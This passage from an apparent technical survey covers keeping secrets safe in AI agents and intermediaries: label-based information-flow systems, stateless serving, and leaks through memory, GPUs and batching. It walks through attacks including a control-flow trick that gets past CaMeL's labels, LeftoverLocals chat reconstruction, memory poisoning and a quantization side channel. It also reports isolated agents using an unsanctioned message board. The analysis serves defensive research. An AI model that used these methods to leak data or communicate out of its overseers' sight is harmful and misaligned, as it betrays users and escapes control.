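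FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built in 2025, is more flexible. Its planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if the result's label is stricter than the label of the planner's context. The planner can open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, so its later tool calls may fail the policy checks.

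Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, to create a calendar event. FIDES hides the emails from the planner and has the quarantined model check whether they contain a request. The planner opens only the true-or-false reply, so the emails influence it by only one bit. If the reply is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without opening it.

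FIDES has two basic policies. It allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is authorized to read it. As in Jacob and colleagues' design, a hostile email can still cause the quarantined model to produce bad output, such as an empty summary.

In both systems, ordinary code makes the final decision. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is important because a model that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can exploit those failures.

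An intermediary could use a simpler version of CaMeL because its task doesn't change from one message to the next. The parties can agree on the whole program and check it before they submit any data. Nikolaou and colleagues translate a CaMeL program into a finite set of states and look for policy violations with a model checker, a tool that searches all possible paths through those states. One of their policies lets an agent disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team approves. The corresponding policy for an intermediary would require every path to the release step to pass through both parties' consent and the ledger.

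If the check fails, the tool returns a path through the program that breaks the policy, and the planner can try to repair the program. The method assumes that loops could run any number of times, so it may reject a safe program, but it doesn't miss violations that occur only after many repetitions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make this analysis difficult. The program for an intermediary may be only a dozen lines long, so the parties could write it in a simpler language.

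### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. This property requires that if the steps an agent actually performed are repeated on data that differs only in its secrets, the public results are identical.

Explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer can learn from which steps the system takes. In the regulator's audit, for example, the system might send a notice with fixed text only if it finds a violation. The text is the same whatever the database contains, so sending it satisfies explicit secrecy, but anyone who sees the notice arrive learns that the system found a violation.

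Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because full noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Their proof also assumes a deterministic model and does not cover timing or the length of network messages.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) criticizes FIDES for not tracking secrets through control flow, meaning the program's choice of what to do next. It also objects to the exception for small values such as true or false, because someone reviewing a run can't tell whether such a value was a harmless release or a leak. Leaking an occasional bit may be acceptable for an office assistant, but an intermediary that answers YES or NO is supposed to release only one bit in total, so a single visible decision could double the amount it releases.

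CaMeL does track some control flow. If a program tests a secret bank balance and sends an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email. But Garby and colleagues got around this with a trick from the 1970s. It uses two public variables, "rich" and "temp", which both start as true:

1. If the balance is above the threshold, set temp to false.
2. If temp is true, set rich to false.
3. If rich is true, send the email.

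When the balance is high, step 1 sets temp to false and CaMeL marks temp as secret. Step 2 therefore leaves rich true and public, and step 3 sends the email. When the balance is low, step 1 does nothing, step 2 sets rich to false, and no email is sent. Whether the email is sent reveals whether the balance is high, even though rich, which controls the sending, is labeled public. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, whereas Denning's rule also covers the branch that doesn't.

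An attacker would need to get this code into the plan, which is hard when the planner reads only a trusted user's request. Garby and colleagues found a second gap that doesn't depend on the details of one branch. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a loop that retries failed attempts, and the labels do not cover that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it, much as repeated comparisons revealed Bob's fortune to Alice.

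### Noninterference for a model that picks words at random

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to close such gaps. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. When a program sends secret text to a model, the conversation becomes secret, and any code in the reply runs under the same label. A program can copy a conversation for one task and discard the copy, or clear the conversation, so programmers can build a quarantine themselves. If a program tests a secret and then tries to write to a public conversation, the system stops it.

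Because models choose tokens at random, the guarantee has to concern probabilities. The theorem, called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, covers two starting points that differ only in data that an observer may not see. Each starting point gives a probability to every result the observer might see, and these probabilities may add up to less than 100% because some runs never finish or the system blocks them. The theorem states that the two sets of probabilities are compatible, meaning that if we take the larger probability for each result, the total is at most 100%.

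For example, suppose that with one secret the program returns YES 50% of the time and NO 40% of the time, and fails to finish in the remaining 10%. With another secret, it could return YES 60% of the time and NO 40%, because the larger of the two percentages for each answer, 60% and 40%, add up to exactly 100%. It could not return YES 70% of the time and NO 30%, because the larger percentages would then be 70% and 40%, which add up to 110%.

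The possible leak therefore depends on how often runs fail. The statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average of their failure rates. If every run finishes, the distance is zero and the observer learns nothing. If runs can fail, failure is another outcome to count in the ledger.

Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove the theorem for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by a model. The same Lean code calls the model, so the proof covers the interpreter that runs and not only a description of it. The theorem covers results but not how long they take, so it doesn't rule out timing leaks.

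A second theorem covers exceptions. A program may relabel untrusted data as trusted without weakening the confidentiality guarantee, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. It may also relax confidentiality without weakening integrity. An intermediary needs the second exception because it has to release something about Bob's plan to Alice. The theorem does not limit what she learns from that release, so the parties have to rely on the number of permitted answers to limit it.

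### Exceptions that apply once

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, start from the fact that labels only get stricter. They prove that if a label blocks an agent from releasing data, the agent can't unblock itself by reading anything else. Most systems would stop there. APPA instead searches for an approved way to continue:

- An authority can issue a ruling that permits one exact tool call. The authority may be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and its powers are set in advance.
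- An approved program can transform the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent can do the reading in a temporary branch, which returns only a value from a fixed list. The main context keeps its old label.

If the obstacle is a missing earlier step, such as a required review, the agent can also complete that step first.

APPA also determines what label a tool call would produce before the call runs. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single operation. A system that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call and detect the confidential data only after the tool had sent the email.

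A ruling doesn't change any label, so an agent can't reuse it for a second call. Kravchenko and colleagues describe the result as authorized and audited release, not general noninterference. Their proofs rely on correct tool descriptions and approved transformations, and don't cover timing channels. A hijacked branch can still return a false answer if that answer is on the list.

Rulings suit an intermediary because several authorities can approve the same release. But Alice should not approve the exact answer herself, because she would see it before Bob did and could block any answer she disliked. Bob could also learn something from her refusal. A fixed rule that both parties accepted beforehand avoids these problems.

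### What the checks cost

AgentDojo, a standard test of AI agents, covers office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues used it to measure how many tasks an agent based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
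| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

On a simple average, the checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only eight percentage points of that loss. In a separate test, 152 prompt injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against either with checks. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding data in variables mainly makes the checks less disruptive.

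Some tasks were lost because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls. With checks off, FIDES performed 17% better with o1, an early reasoning model, than with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so newer models probably lose fewer tasks this way. Other losses will remain because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what a prompt injection is meant to make it do.

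These results provide more evidence about handling hostile instructions than about protecting secrets. In the tests, FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, but an intermediary's inputs are both untrusted and confidential.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to label systems because, in practice, an agent without labels often asks a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on FIDES but gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid violations.

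Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the user may endorse an email that contains a hidden instruction. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent option for confidentiality because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

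On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On WASP, a second benchmark, it needed no approvals, but no task there required the planner to choose its actions based on untrusted data. An intermediary can't easily ask for approval, since anyone who inspected the data would see both parties' secrets, so the relevant measure for an intermediary is how many tasks it completes without approvals.

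The other 2026 systems had smaller reported losses. An agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in the LLMbda calculus completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Those checks halve CaMeL's success rate. Only two of 1,296 attacks on the new agent succeeded. APPA completed between 64% and 91% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected trials. If those trials were independent, the true success rate of similar attacks is probably below about 0.2%, but a determined attacker would try different ones.

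Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can use labels without writing the tracking code themselves, but they still have to decide which data is confidential and who may read it.

### Labels on training data

The labels described so far cover only what enters a run, but a model's weights can also contain secrets if someone trained it on private documents. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes an intermediary on old contracts, including some of Alice's, and then uses it for a negotiation between Alice and Bob. An answer could reveal a term from one of her contracts even if she never submitted that contract, and labels on the context would not show where the term came from.

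In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2024), Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues extend noninterference to this case. They divide the training data into security domains, such as the code repositories of different teams in a company, and each user may access some of these domains. The model satisfies noninterference if retraining it with different data in the domains a user can't access would leave the probability of every possible output for that user exactly the same.

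A company could meet this requirement by training a separate model for each combination of domains, but 50 domains have more than a quadrillion combinations. Tiwari and colleagues instead train one small module, called an expert, on each domain. When a user sends a request, the system works in three steps:

1. It excludes every expert whose domain the user may not access.
2. A gating function chooses the few remaining experts that are most relevant to the request.
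3. The system combines their outputs, or merges their weights, to produce one answer.

The second and third steps must not use information from the forbidden domains either. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models also divide their work among modules, but they don't meet this requirement because they use all the training data to learn how to choose experts. If a forbidden document affected that choice, it could affect the answer even with its own expert switched off.

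Tiwari and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and OPT, two early language models, with Reddit posts and computer code divided into simulated domains. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with a model trained only on public data, the separate experts improved perplexity by 38% on the posts and by 44% to 62% on the code. Running the experts in parallel added at most 1.9% to the response time. The results show that the method works, but these models are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how much the method would help a model that can judge a business plan.

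The guarantee also depends on dividing the data correctly. If a copy of Alice's contract ends up in a domain that Bob may access, the system will use it for him. Each domain needs its own expert, so Tiwari and colleagues consider the method too resource-intensive for millions of individual users and suggest differential privacy for them instead.

When Alice and Bob negotiate, both receive the answer, so the reader sets allow the system to activate only experts trained on data that both may read. This excludes experts trained on Alice's contracts, even if she would like the model to use them. She would have to submit the relevant contracts as part of her input, where the release rule applies to them.

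## Forbidding memory between runs

Labels and release rules govern what a model can do with Alice's contracts during a run, but they don't help if a copy is still in the machine when the next customer arrives. For this reason, Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must be memoryless, and Shumailov and colleagues require the same of a TCME.

Suppose that run k receives the declared inputs xₖ and releases the answer yₖ. With the model and prompt fixed, the system is stateless if

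P(yₖ | xₖ, everything from earlier runs) = P(yₖ | xₖ)

Forbidding memory between runs means that someone who knows a run's declared inputs could not predict its answer any better by also knowing the system's whole history. This is noninterference applied over time, because changing Monday's inputs has no visible effect on Tuesday's run.

If the equation holds, a later run cannot reveal what Alice submitted earlier or treat her differently because of it, and the parties can trace every answer to inputs they know about. If Bob disputes a verdict, they can rerun the model with the same inputs and random seed and check that it gives the same answer. This check would not be reliable if an earlier conversation could also affect the verdict. Statelessness does not limit what the answers reveal, so Alice can still learn a secret by asking repeated questions.

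### Where state can sit

A language model that only reads its weights satisfies the equation, but the software and hardware around it often don't.

| Where state can sit | How it gets there | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The operator trains the model on past inputs | Read-only weights |
| Logs | The server records requests for debugging or billing | No logging of content |
| Saved chats | The application stores them so that users can continue later | No permanent storage |
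| Main memory | Software copies the text and leaves the copies behind | Overwriting the copies, restarting the program, power cycling |
| KV cache | The server keeps it to avoid processing the same text twice | Deleting it after each run |
| Recurrent state | Some models maintain a numerical summary of the text so far | Starting each run from a blank state |
| Memory inside the GPU | The hardware doesn't clear it between programs | Clearing it after each computation, power cycling |

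Shumailov and colleagues suggest protecting the weights by either forbidding every operation that could modify them or building the model as a separate chip that can't hold state. The system should keep everything else in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and reset that memory after each run. Apple promises similar servers for its cloud AI. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues judged that Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs had no built-in mechanism to ensure statelessness. Operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between runs, which is expensive.

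Ordinary software leaves a lot of data behind. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested programs that people use to run open models on their own computers, often for privacy. For each prompt, they checked that a marker with 122 random bits was absent from the place they planned to search, added it to the prompt, and searched for it again after the model answered.

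They found the leftover text in the program's memory. Several components, such as the one that parses requests and the one that fits the text into a chat template, had made their own copies, and the program freed that memory without erasing it when they finished. Adding code to overwrite the copies removed much but not all of the leftover text. Some applications also wrote prompts to disk unencrypted. In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one logged-in user could restore another user's saved conversation in all 200 trials.

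The parties to an intermediary could use the same test before they trust it with real secrets. Finding the marker after a run proves the system keeps state. Not finding it is weaker evidence that the system keeps none, because the search covers only the places the testers thought of, and a text search can't find a prompt stored as a list of numbers.

KV caches hold prompts in that form, and operators keep the caches so that later requests can reuse them. *LMCache* (2025), a paper on cache-management software, reports that these caches increasingly outgrow the GPU's memory. Operators therefore move them to main memory or other storage, where they remain available for much later requests. Such a cache often serves all customers. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the software looks up entries by the text alone, without recording whose request created them. Any request that begins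 with the same text reuses those entries, which also makes timing attacks possible.

An intermediary can safely keep the cache entries for the agreed prompt if the prompt comes first. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so these entries are the same whatever the parties submit afterward. The server can compute them once, store them read-only, and delete every entry from the first private token onward.

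### LeftoverLocals

Deleting data in software is not enough if the hardware keeps a copy. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that GPUs from several makers had this problem.

A GPU runs a language model as a long series of small programs called kernels. While a kernel runs, it keeps frequently used numbers in a small, fast area called local memory. On the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, for example, 84 groups of processors each have 64 KB of local memory, or about 5 MB in total. On the affected GPUs, nothing reliably cleared this memory when a kernel ended. The next kernel could read the leftover data, even if a different user was running that kernel.

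The attacker's program needs fewer than ten lines of code and no special privileges. It repeatedly starts a kernel that copies whatever is in local memory. On the AMD card, each copy yields about 5.5 MB, which adds up to about 181 MB for one query to a model with seven billion weights. Trail of Bits used this to reconstruct another user's chat:

1. The attacker collects fragments of the weights over several queries and works out which open model the victim is running. The attacker can then download the complete weights.
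2. The attacker watches for the input to the model's last layer. This is a list of numbers only about 4 KB long, so all of it fits in local memory.
3. The attacker multiplies these numbers by the public weights of the last layer, just as the victim's GPU does, and obtains the next word of the answer.

The reconstructed text had occasional missing, repeated or wrong words but was easy to follow. The attacker has to use the same GPU at the same time as the victim, and Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs in this way. The researchers replaced one of llama.cpp's routines with a more conventional version to simplify the demonstration.

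The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and observed the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, but not on the Intel GPU they tested. Google later found it on some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm said their products were not affected.

Apple fixed the problem in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 chip still leaked in January 2024. Qualcomm issued a firmware patch for some devices, and Imagination had released a fix in December 2023. According to AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company began releasing driver updates in May 2024 and, as of a July 2025 revision, still planned some for October.

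AMD's fix is a new mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears its registers between them. It is off by default because it slows the GPU when several programs share it, so an administrator has to turn it on. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes an optional mode with the same drawbacks for leftover data in registers, the even smaller memory that holds the numbers a processor is working on. On Linux, the driver can load a "cleaner shader", which Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* describes as GPU code that clears both local memory and registers.

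Clearing memory correctly is difficult. Before the disclosure, one open-source driver for AMD GPUs already wiped local memory, but it used a separate kernel, so an attacker's kernel could run between the computation and the wipe. The two have to form a single step that nothing can interrupt. Programmers can also add instructions at the end of each kernel that overwrite the data with zeros, but the compiler may remove them because nothing reads the zeros afterward.

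AMD's mode clears data between programs, not between runs, so it would not automatically make an intermediary stateless. If one server program handles Alice's run and then Carol's, the mode may not clear the data in between. The operator would have to start a new program for each run or clear the memory explicitly.

### Models with a running summary

Many recent models have another kind of state. A KV cache grows with every token, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 therefore use ordinary attention in only some of their layers. The others keep a recurrent state, a block of numbers of fixed size that the model updates with each token. In one common design, the update is

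S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

Here S is a 128-by-128 matrix, I is the identity matrix, and k and v are the new token's key and value. α controls how quickly old content fades, and β controls how strongly the new token replaces what S already holds under a similar key.

A KV cache has separate entries for each token, but each number in S mixes contributions from many tokens, so if Alice asks the operator to remove one sentence, there is no entry to delete. Removing the sentence from the visible chat doesn't help if the server continues from the same S.

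Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, measured how much private information this state holds. They wrote conversations for invented people. Each person had a private condition, a secret "vault word" and rules for responding to certain commands, and each of these had four possible values. They trained simple classifiers on the states from some people's conversations and tested them on the states from other people's.

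The classifiers received very little of the state. For Qwen3.5-2B, they got 8,192 of its 4.7 million numbers, or 0.17%, and each number was rounded so coarsely that it could take only nine values. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with new data:

| What the classifier predicted | Correct in the first run | Correct in the second run | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 84% | 89% | 25% |
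| Vault word | 43% | 34% | 25% |
| Both of these | 37% | 30% | 6% |
| One response rule (range over three rules) | 35–50% | 41–48% | 25% |

On a smaller model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, an attacker with a similar sample could identify the response rule every time and the private condition in 69% and 83% of cases. An attacker who knew which numbers to choose needed only 32 to identify the condition 75% of the time.

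Fu and colleagues then continued the Qwen conversations with up to 24 turns on public topics and applied the original classifiers without retraining them. After 24 turns, the classifiers still identified the private condition for 42% of people and the response rule for 45%. In control conversations with the same public text but without the original private details, the figures were 21% and 26%. So the information faded but did not disappear. These conversations were under 1,000 tokens, and it is unclear how much of the information would survive a long business plan.

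To test whether information in the recurrent state affects what the model does next, Fu and colleagues also moved state between conversations. They took pairs with the same public text but different private rules for one command. Just before the command, they replaced one conversation's recurrent state with the other's and left the KV cache alone. In all 384 pairs, this raised the odds of the answer that the other conversation's rule required, relative to the original answer. The average increase was 1.81 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about six. After 24 public turns it was still 1.59. Copying a conversation's state onto itself changed nothing. A server that deletes the KV cache but keeps the recurrent state therefore still holds information from the conversation that can affect the model's answers.

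### Guessing someone's age from a GPU's power use

The classifiers had direct access to numbers from the state, which an outsider normally can't get. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether the state also affects the power a chip draws.

The first test used a small chip programmed to carry out one of the model's calculations with the recurrent state in a fixed sequence of steps. Power measurements alone were enough to identify the private condition of 51 of 64 new people and the vault word of 49. This attack requires physical access to the chip and many repetitions of the calculation, but it shows that a fixed sequence of steps does not hide the data.

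The second test used an Nvidia A100, a common data-center GPU, and 300 synthetic authors of online comments. With direct access to a small part of Qwen's state, a classifier could estimate an author's age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. To get at the age through power use, Fu and colleagues used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a model in which every token activates six "experts" in each layer. The recurrent state influences which ones:

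1. The server processes 16 conversations together. One is the target's, and the other 15 are copies of a public reference conversation. All 16 continue with the same eight public tokens.
2. The 15 copies activate the same experts, so any additional ones come from the target. A batch with only reference copies activates 1,920 groups of experts across all layers and tokens. In a validation test, the target's conversation added between 209 and 465.
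3. The additional work makes the batch take longer, so the GPU's power use drops later. The observer notes the time of the drop and subtracts the time for a batch with only reference copies.
4. The observer repeats this with four different references and estimates the person's age from the four differences.

For 60 authors not used in training, the average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 for guessing the median. In this version, only the recurrent state came from the target's private text, so the KV cache can't explain the result. The measurements took just over five minutes per author.

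The observer used an ordinary user account, which could not read the text, the answers or the GPU's memory. The victim's model ran in its own partition of the GPU, but the account could read the whole GPU's power use through Nvidia's monitoring software. After an earlier attack, Nvidia had recommended turning off such readings for partitioned GPUs and confidential computing.

In a more realistic version, the same account also sent the public requests, and the server kept each person's complete conversation state. The average error rose to 9.6 years, only 1.7 years better than guessing. Even this result required a service that lets an outsider add text to someone else's stored conversation, and few services would have a reason to allow that. The attacker also needed reference conversations and a calibration session. The experiment is stronger evidence that recurrent state leaks into power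 use than that strangers can currently learn much from the leak.

Fu and colleagues recommend giving recurrent state the same protection as the prompt it came from, and clearing or recomputing it when a session ends. This is easy for an intermediary, since it never needs to continue an old session. It would also stop the attack on the A100, which depends on sending new requests to a conversation the server has kept.

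### State outside the machine

Even if everything in the machine is erased, information can come back from outside. In *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) found that a stateless model can carry information from one interaction to another when its outputs return as inputs. Agents can also communicate through systems they share. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

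Statelessness is a property of the whole loop, which includes the model, the server, every system the model can write to, and anyone who feeds its earlier answers back to it. Suppose a regulator uses a model to audit a company, the model writes its verdict to the company's database, and next month's audit reads that database. The second verdict may depend on the first, even though the model itself retained nothing between audits.

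The parties can prevent the model from carrying information between runs by denying it write access to anything a later run will read. If a later run needs an earlier answer, they should declare it as an input so that everyone knows about it. The limit on outputs also helps, because a run that can answer only YES or NO passes at most one bit to a later run through its answer, while a page of free text can pass thousands.

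### What forgetting costs

Some tasks need memory. In the word game Hangman, the host thinks of a secret word and the player guesses its letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chatbot can't host the game properly if each reply depends only on the visible conversation.

The host's replies must all fit one fixed secret, and the conversation must leave at least two secrets possible until the rules of the game settle the matter. Suppose the player has found "c" and "a" in a three-letter word, so it could be "cat" or "car", and now guesses "t". The host must reveal the letter if the word is "cat" and say no if it is "car". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the chatbot has the same probabilities for its reply. Even if it chooses replies at random, it can't be certain to say yes in one case and no in the other.

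The proof assumes that the secret can vary while everything the chatbot receives stays the same. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that always chooses "cat", or one that computes the word from the player's first message and a secret key in its fixed instructions, since that chatbot could recompute the same word each turn. The result applies to a secret that the model chooses afresh and cannot store.

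Ordinary chatbots usually have no private memory between turns, because chat services discard a model's hidden reasoning after each reply. Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models on Hangman and on a game where the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model for its secret, and in the others they asked whether the secret was one of five candidates that all fit the conversation so far. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had named.

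Without memory, the models passed 2% to 12% of the time in Hangman and 2% to 26% in the illness game. Four existing memory systems did little better in Hangman, at 0% to 14%, because they store what is in the conversation, and the secret is not there. When the models had a private notepad that the software updated on every turn, they passed Hangman 76% to 100% of the time with the best method. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens. The illness game remained harder for some models, and one passed only 18% of the time with the same method.

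An intermediary has this problem only when a task extends over several runs. Within a run, it can keep a secret in its context and lose it at the end. But suppose the regulator's model picks ten files at random for inspection, and the company must not find out which ones until the audit ends a week later. If the audit is split into separate runs, the model's choice isn't carried over from one run to the next. Ordinary code could make the choice instead and pass it to each run as a declared input hidden from the company. This input is still memory, but the parties can see what it contains and when the system deletes it.

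The more familiar drawback is the loss of personalization. A stateless travel assistant has to ask every time whether its user prefers an aisle seat. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, measures how much memory helps and how much it leaks to someone who can question the assistant. The researchers hid random codes in old conversations, then tried to get the assistant to repeat them. When Gemma 3 12B could look up one stored passage per question, it answered 46% of questions about the user correctly and revealed 47% of the codes. With six passages, it answered 66% correctly and revealed about 90% of the codes.

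Storing only key facts instead of whole conversations gave a better tradeoff. On average, it reduced the share of revealed codes from 73% to 29%, while the share of correct answers fell only from 57% to 52%. However, summaries tend to drop details like random codes, and they may not drop mentions of an illness or a debt as readily.

For an intermediary, losing personalization is mostly an advantage, since Bob would not want the model to retain Alice's preferences from earlier deals. If Alice wants the model to use background information, she can keep it herself and submit it each time.

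### Permitting memory under control

Some systems need to keep data between requests, and they can store its labels with it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that retrieves an invoice on Monday and is asked to pay it on Tuesday. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice, and perhaps hidden instructions. Both can remain in storage without causing harm until the payment.

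SPA extends CaMeL, in which one model writes a plan before it has access to any untrusted data. The system stores each result as a value, its labels, and a description of what the value represents. In a later run, the planning model receives the description but not the value, so it can tell that an invoice is available without reading any text an attacker put in it. Its plan includes a step that retrieves the invoice along with its stored labels.

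Before anything runs, ordinary code checks the whole plan and rejects it if a tool would receive data that is too confidential for it or not trustworthy enough. The check covers both branches of every condition, as Denning's rule requires, which avoids the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. A rejection ends the request. The planning model gets no second attempt, so it can't use repeated rejections to find a plan that passes.

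In the example, the account number came from an untrusted invoice, so SPA would block the payment. It would also block payment of an honest invoice from the same source. Girrens and Wang divided 97 AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests to measure how much the label checks reduce task completion. When nobody attacked it, SPA completed 62.5% of the tasks without the checks and 35.3% with them, mainly because the checks rejected plans that used untrusted data for actions that required trusted data.

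The evidence for the security benefit is weaker. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of trials with the checks and 0.3% without them. Even when the planning model could read the stored values, the rate was only 0.6%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used was not designed for delayed effects. Their results show that labels can survive from one request to the next and that later requests can usually find the data they need. The tests did not measure how well SPA would resist an attack on its memory.

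SPA also has only one user, so an intermediary would need to modify the design. The descriptions its planning model receives include which earlier request produced each value. If Bob's planning model received a description showing that Alice had asked for a comparison of merger offers last week, confidential information would leak even if the model opened no stored value, so the descriptions would need labels too.

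Anyone who permits memory also has to be able to delete it. Chen and colleagues tested deletion with the same hidden codes in 50 sets of conversations. When Gemma's memory held key-fact summaries, attackers could recover 21% of the codes. Deleting the codes from the original conversations did not lower that rate, because the summaries had not changed. The rate fell to zero when the system also rewrote the summaries from the cleaned text, deleted them, or replaced each code with a redaction mark.

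Those tests checked only for exact copies, so they would have missed a secret that had been paraphrased. Chen and colleagues did not examine caches either. An operator who promises to delete Alice's business plan has to find everything the system derived from it, which gets harder the longer the system uses the plan. Erasing everything after each run makes that search unnecessary.

An attacker can also use a document or webpage to make an assistant save a false memory about its user, which is called *sleeper memory poisoning*. In *Hidden in Memory*, the attack succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts against an assistant based on GPT-5.5 and up to 95% against one based on Kimi-K2.6. Once saved, a false memory led to the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

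An intermediary with memory would give Alice the same opportunity. Her business plan could include a sentence that makes the model record that Bob's figures are unreliable, and every later run that involved Bob would start with that note. Bob might not be a party to the run in which she planted it, in which case he could not object. Labels could mark the note as untrusted and from Alice, but the model might still be influenced by it. With a stateless intermediary, the sentence could affect only the run in which Alice submitted it.

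## Leaks between users who share a machine

Erasing everything after a run does not protect the parties from someone who uses the machine during it. Suppose a server compares Alice's and Bob's business plans while answering questions from Carol, who is not part of their deal. Although no stored state connects her requests to theirs, she could learn about the plans if her answers, or the time they take, depend on what else the machine is processing.

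To save money, serving software collects requests from several users into a batch, passes them through the model together and returns each result to the right user. A GPU has to read billions of weights from memory to produce a token, and it can then apply them to dozens of requests almost as fast as to one. Running each request alone would leave most of the GPU's computing power unused.

The parties need noninterference, meaning that Bob's plan must not affect Carol's output. Batching should provide this because the model processes each request as separate rows of numbers, but some models and serving programs let the rows affect each other.

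### Limited places and shared scales

In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert accepts a fixed number of tokens per batch, choosing those with the highest scores. If Carol's tokens fill an expert, one of Bob's may lose its place, and his answer may change. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks from 2024 that used this effect. One recovered another user's prompt by exploiting how the software breaks ties between equal scores. The other overfilled experts to degrade or manipulate other users' answers.

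Their own attack exploits quantization, which saves memory and time by rounding numbers to a coarse scale, such as the 256 values that fit in 8 bits. Static quantization uses a scale that the operator chose in advance. Dynamic quantization computes the scale from the numbers it is about to round:

step size = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

If the software sets the scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, one user's numbers can change how everyone's numbers are rounded. Suppose Carol's numbers range from −1 to 1. When she is alone in the batch, the step size is about 0.008, and her 0.30 rounds to 0.298. If Bob's request contains a 9, the step size grows to about 0.039, and her 0.30 rounds to 0.314. This happens in layer after layer, so the probabilities Carol receives depend slightly on Bob's text.

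If Carol knows which open model the server runs, she can repeat her request on her own computer alongside each candidate for Bob's next token. When the probability of her top token matches the probability the server returned, she has probably found his token. Foerster and colleagues tried this on three small models with two users per batch and recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in secrets of up to 20 tokens. For text similar to the model's training data, they needed an average of 424 to 1,343 candidates per token, compared with about 25,000 with random guessing. These figures exclude attempts that ran for more than four hours, as about 90% did on the smallest model with unfamiliar kinds of text.

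A busy commercial service would be a harder target. The largest model tested had only 135 million weights, and real services add noise. When Foerster and colleagues sent one prompt 20 times through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, the probabilities varied even with the setting that should remove randomness. Larger batches also add noise, although an attacker could fill the rest of the batch with copies of her own request.

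Computing a separate scale for each token prevents this leak. It is also more accurate, and often faster because the GPU doesn't have to compare numbers across the batch. Many serving programs already do this, but Foerster and colleagues found that batch-wide scaling was the default in one mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, and in the dynamic quantization tools of PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, two general machine-learning frameworks. An intermediary that releases only YES or NO also gives an attacker no probabilities to compare.

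### Rounding that depends on the load

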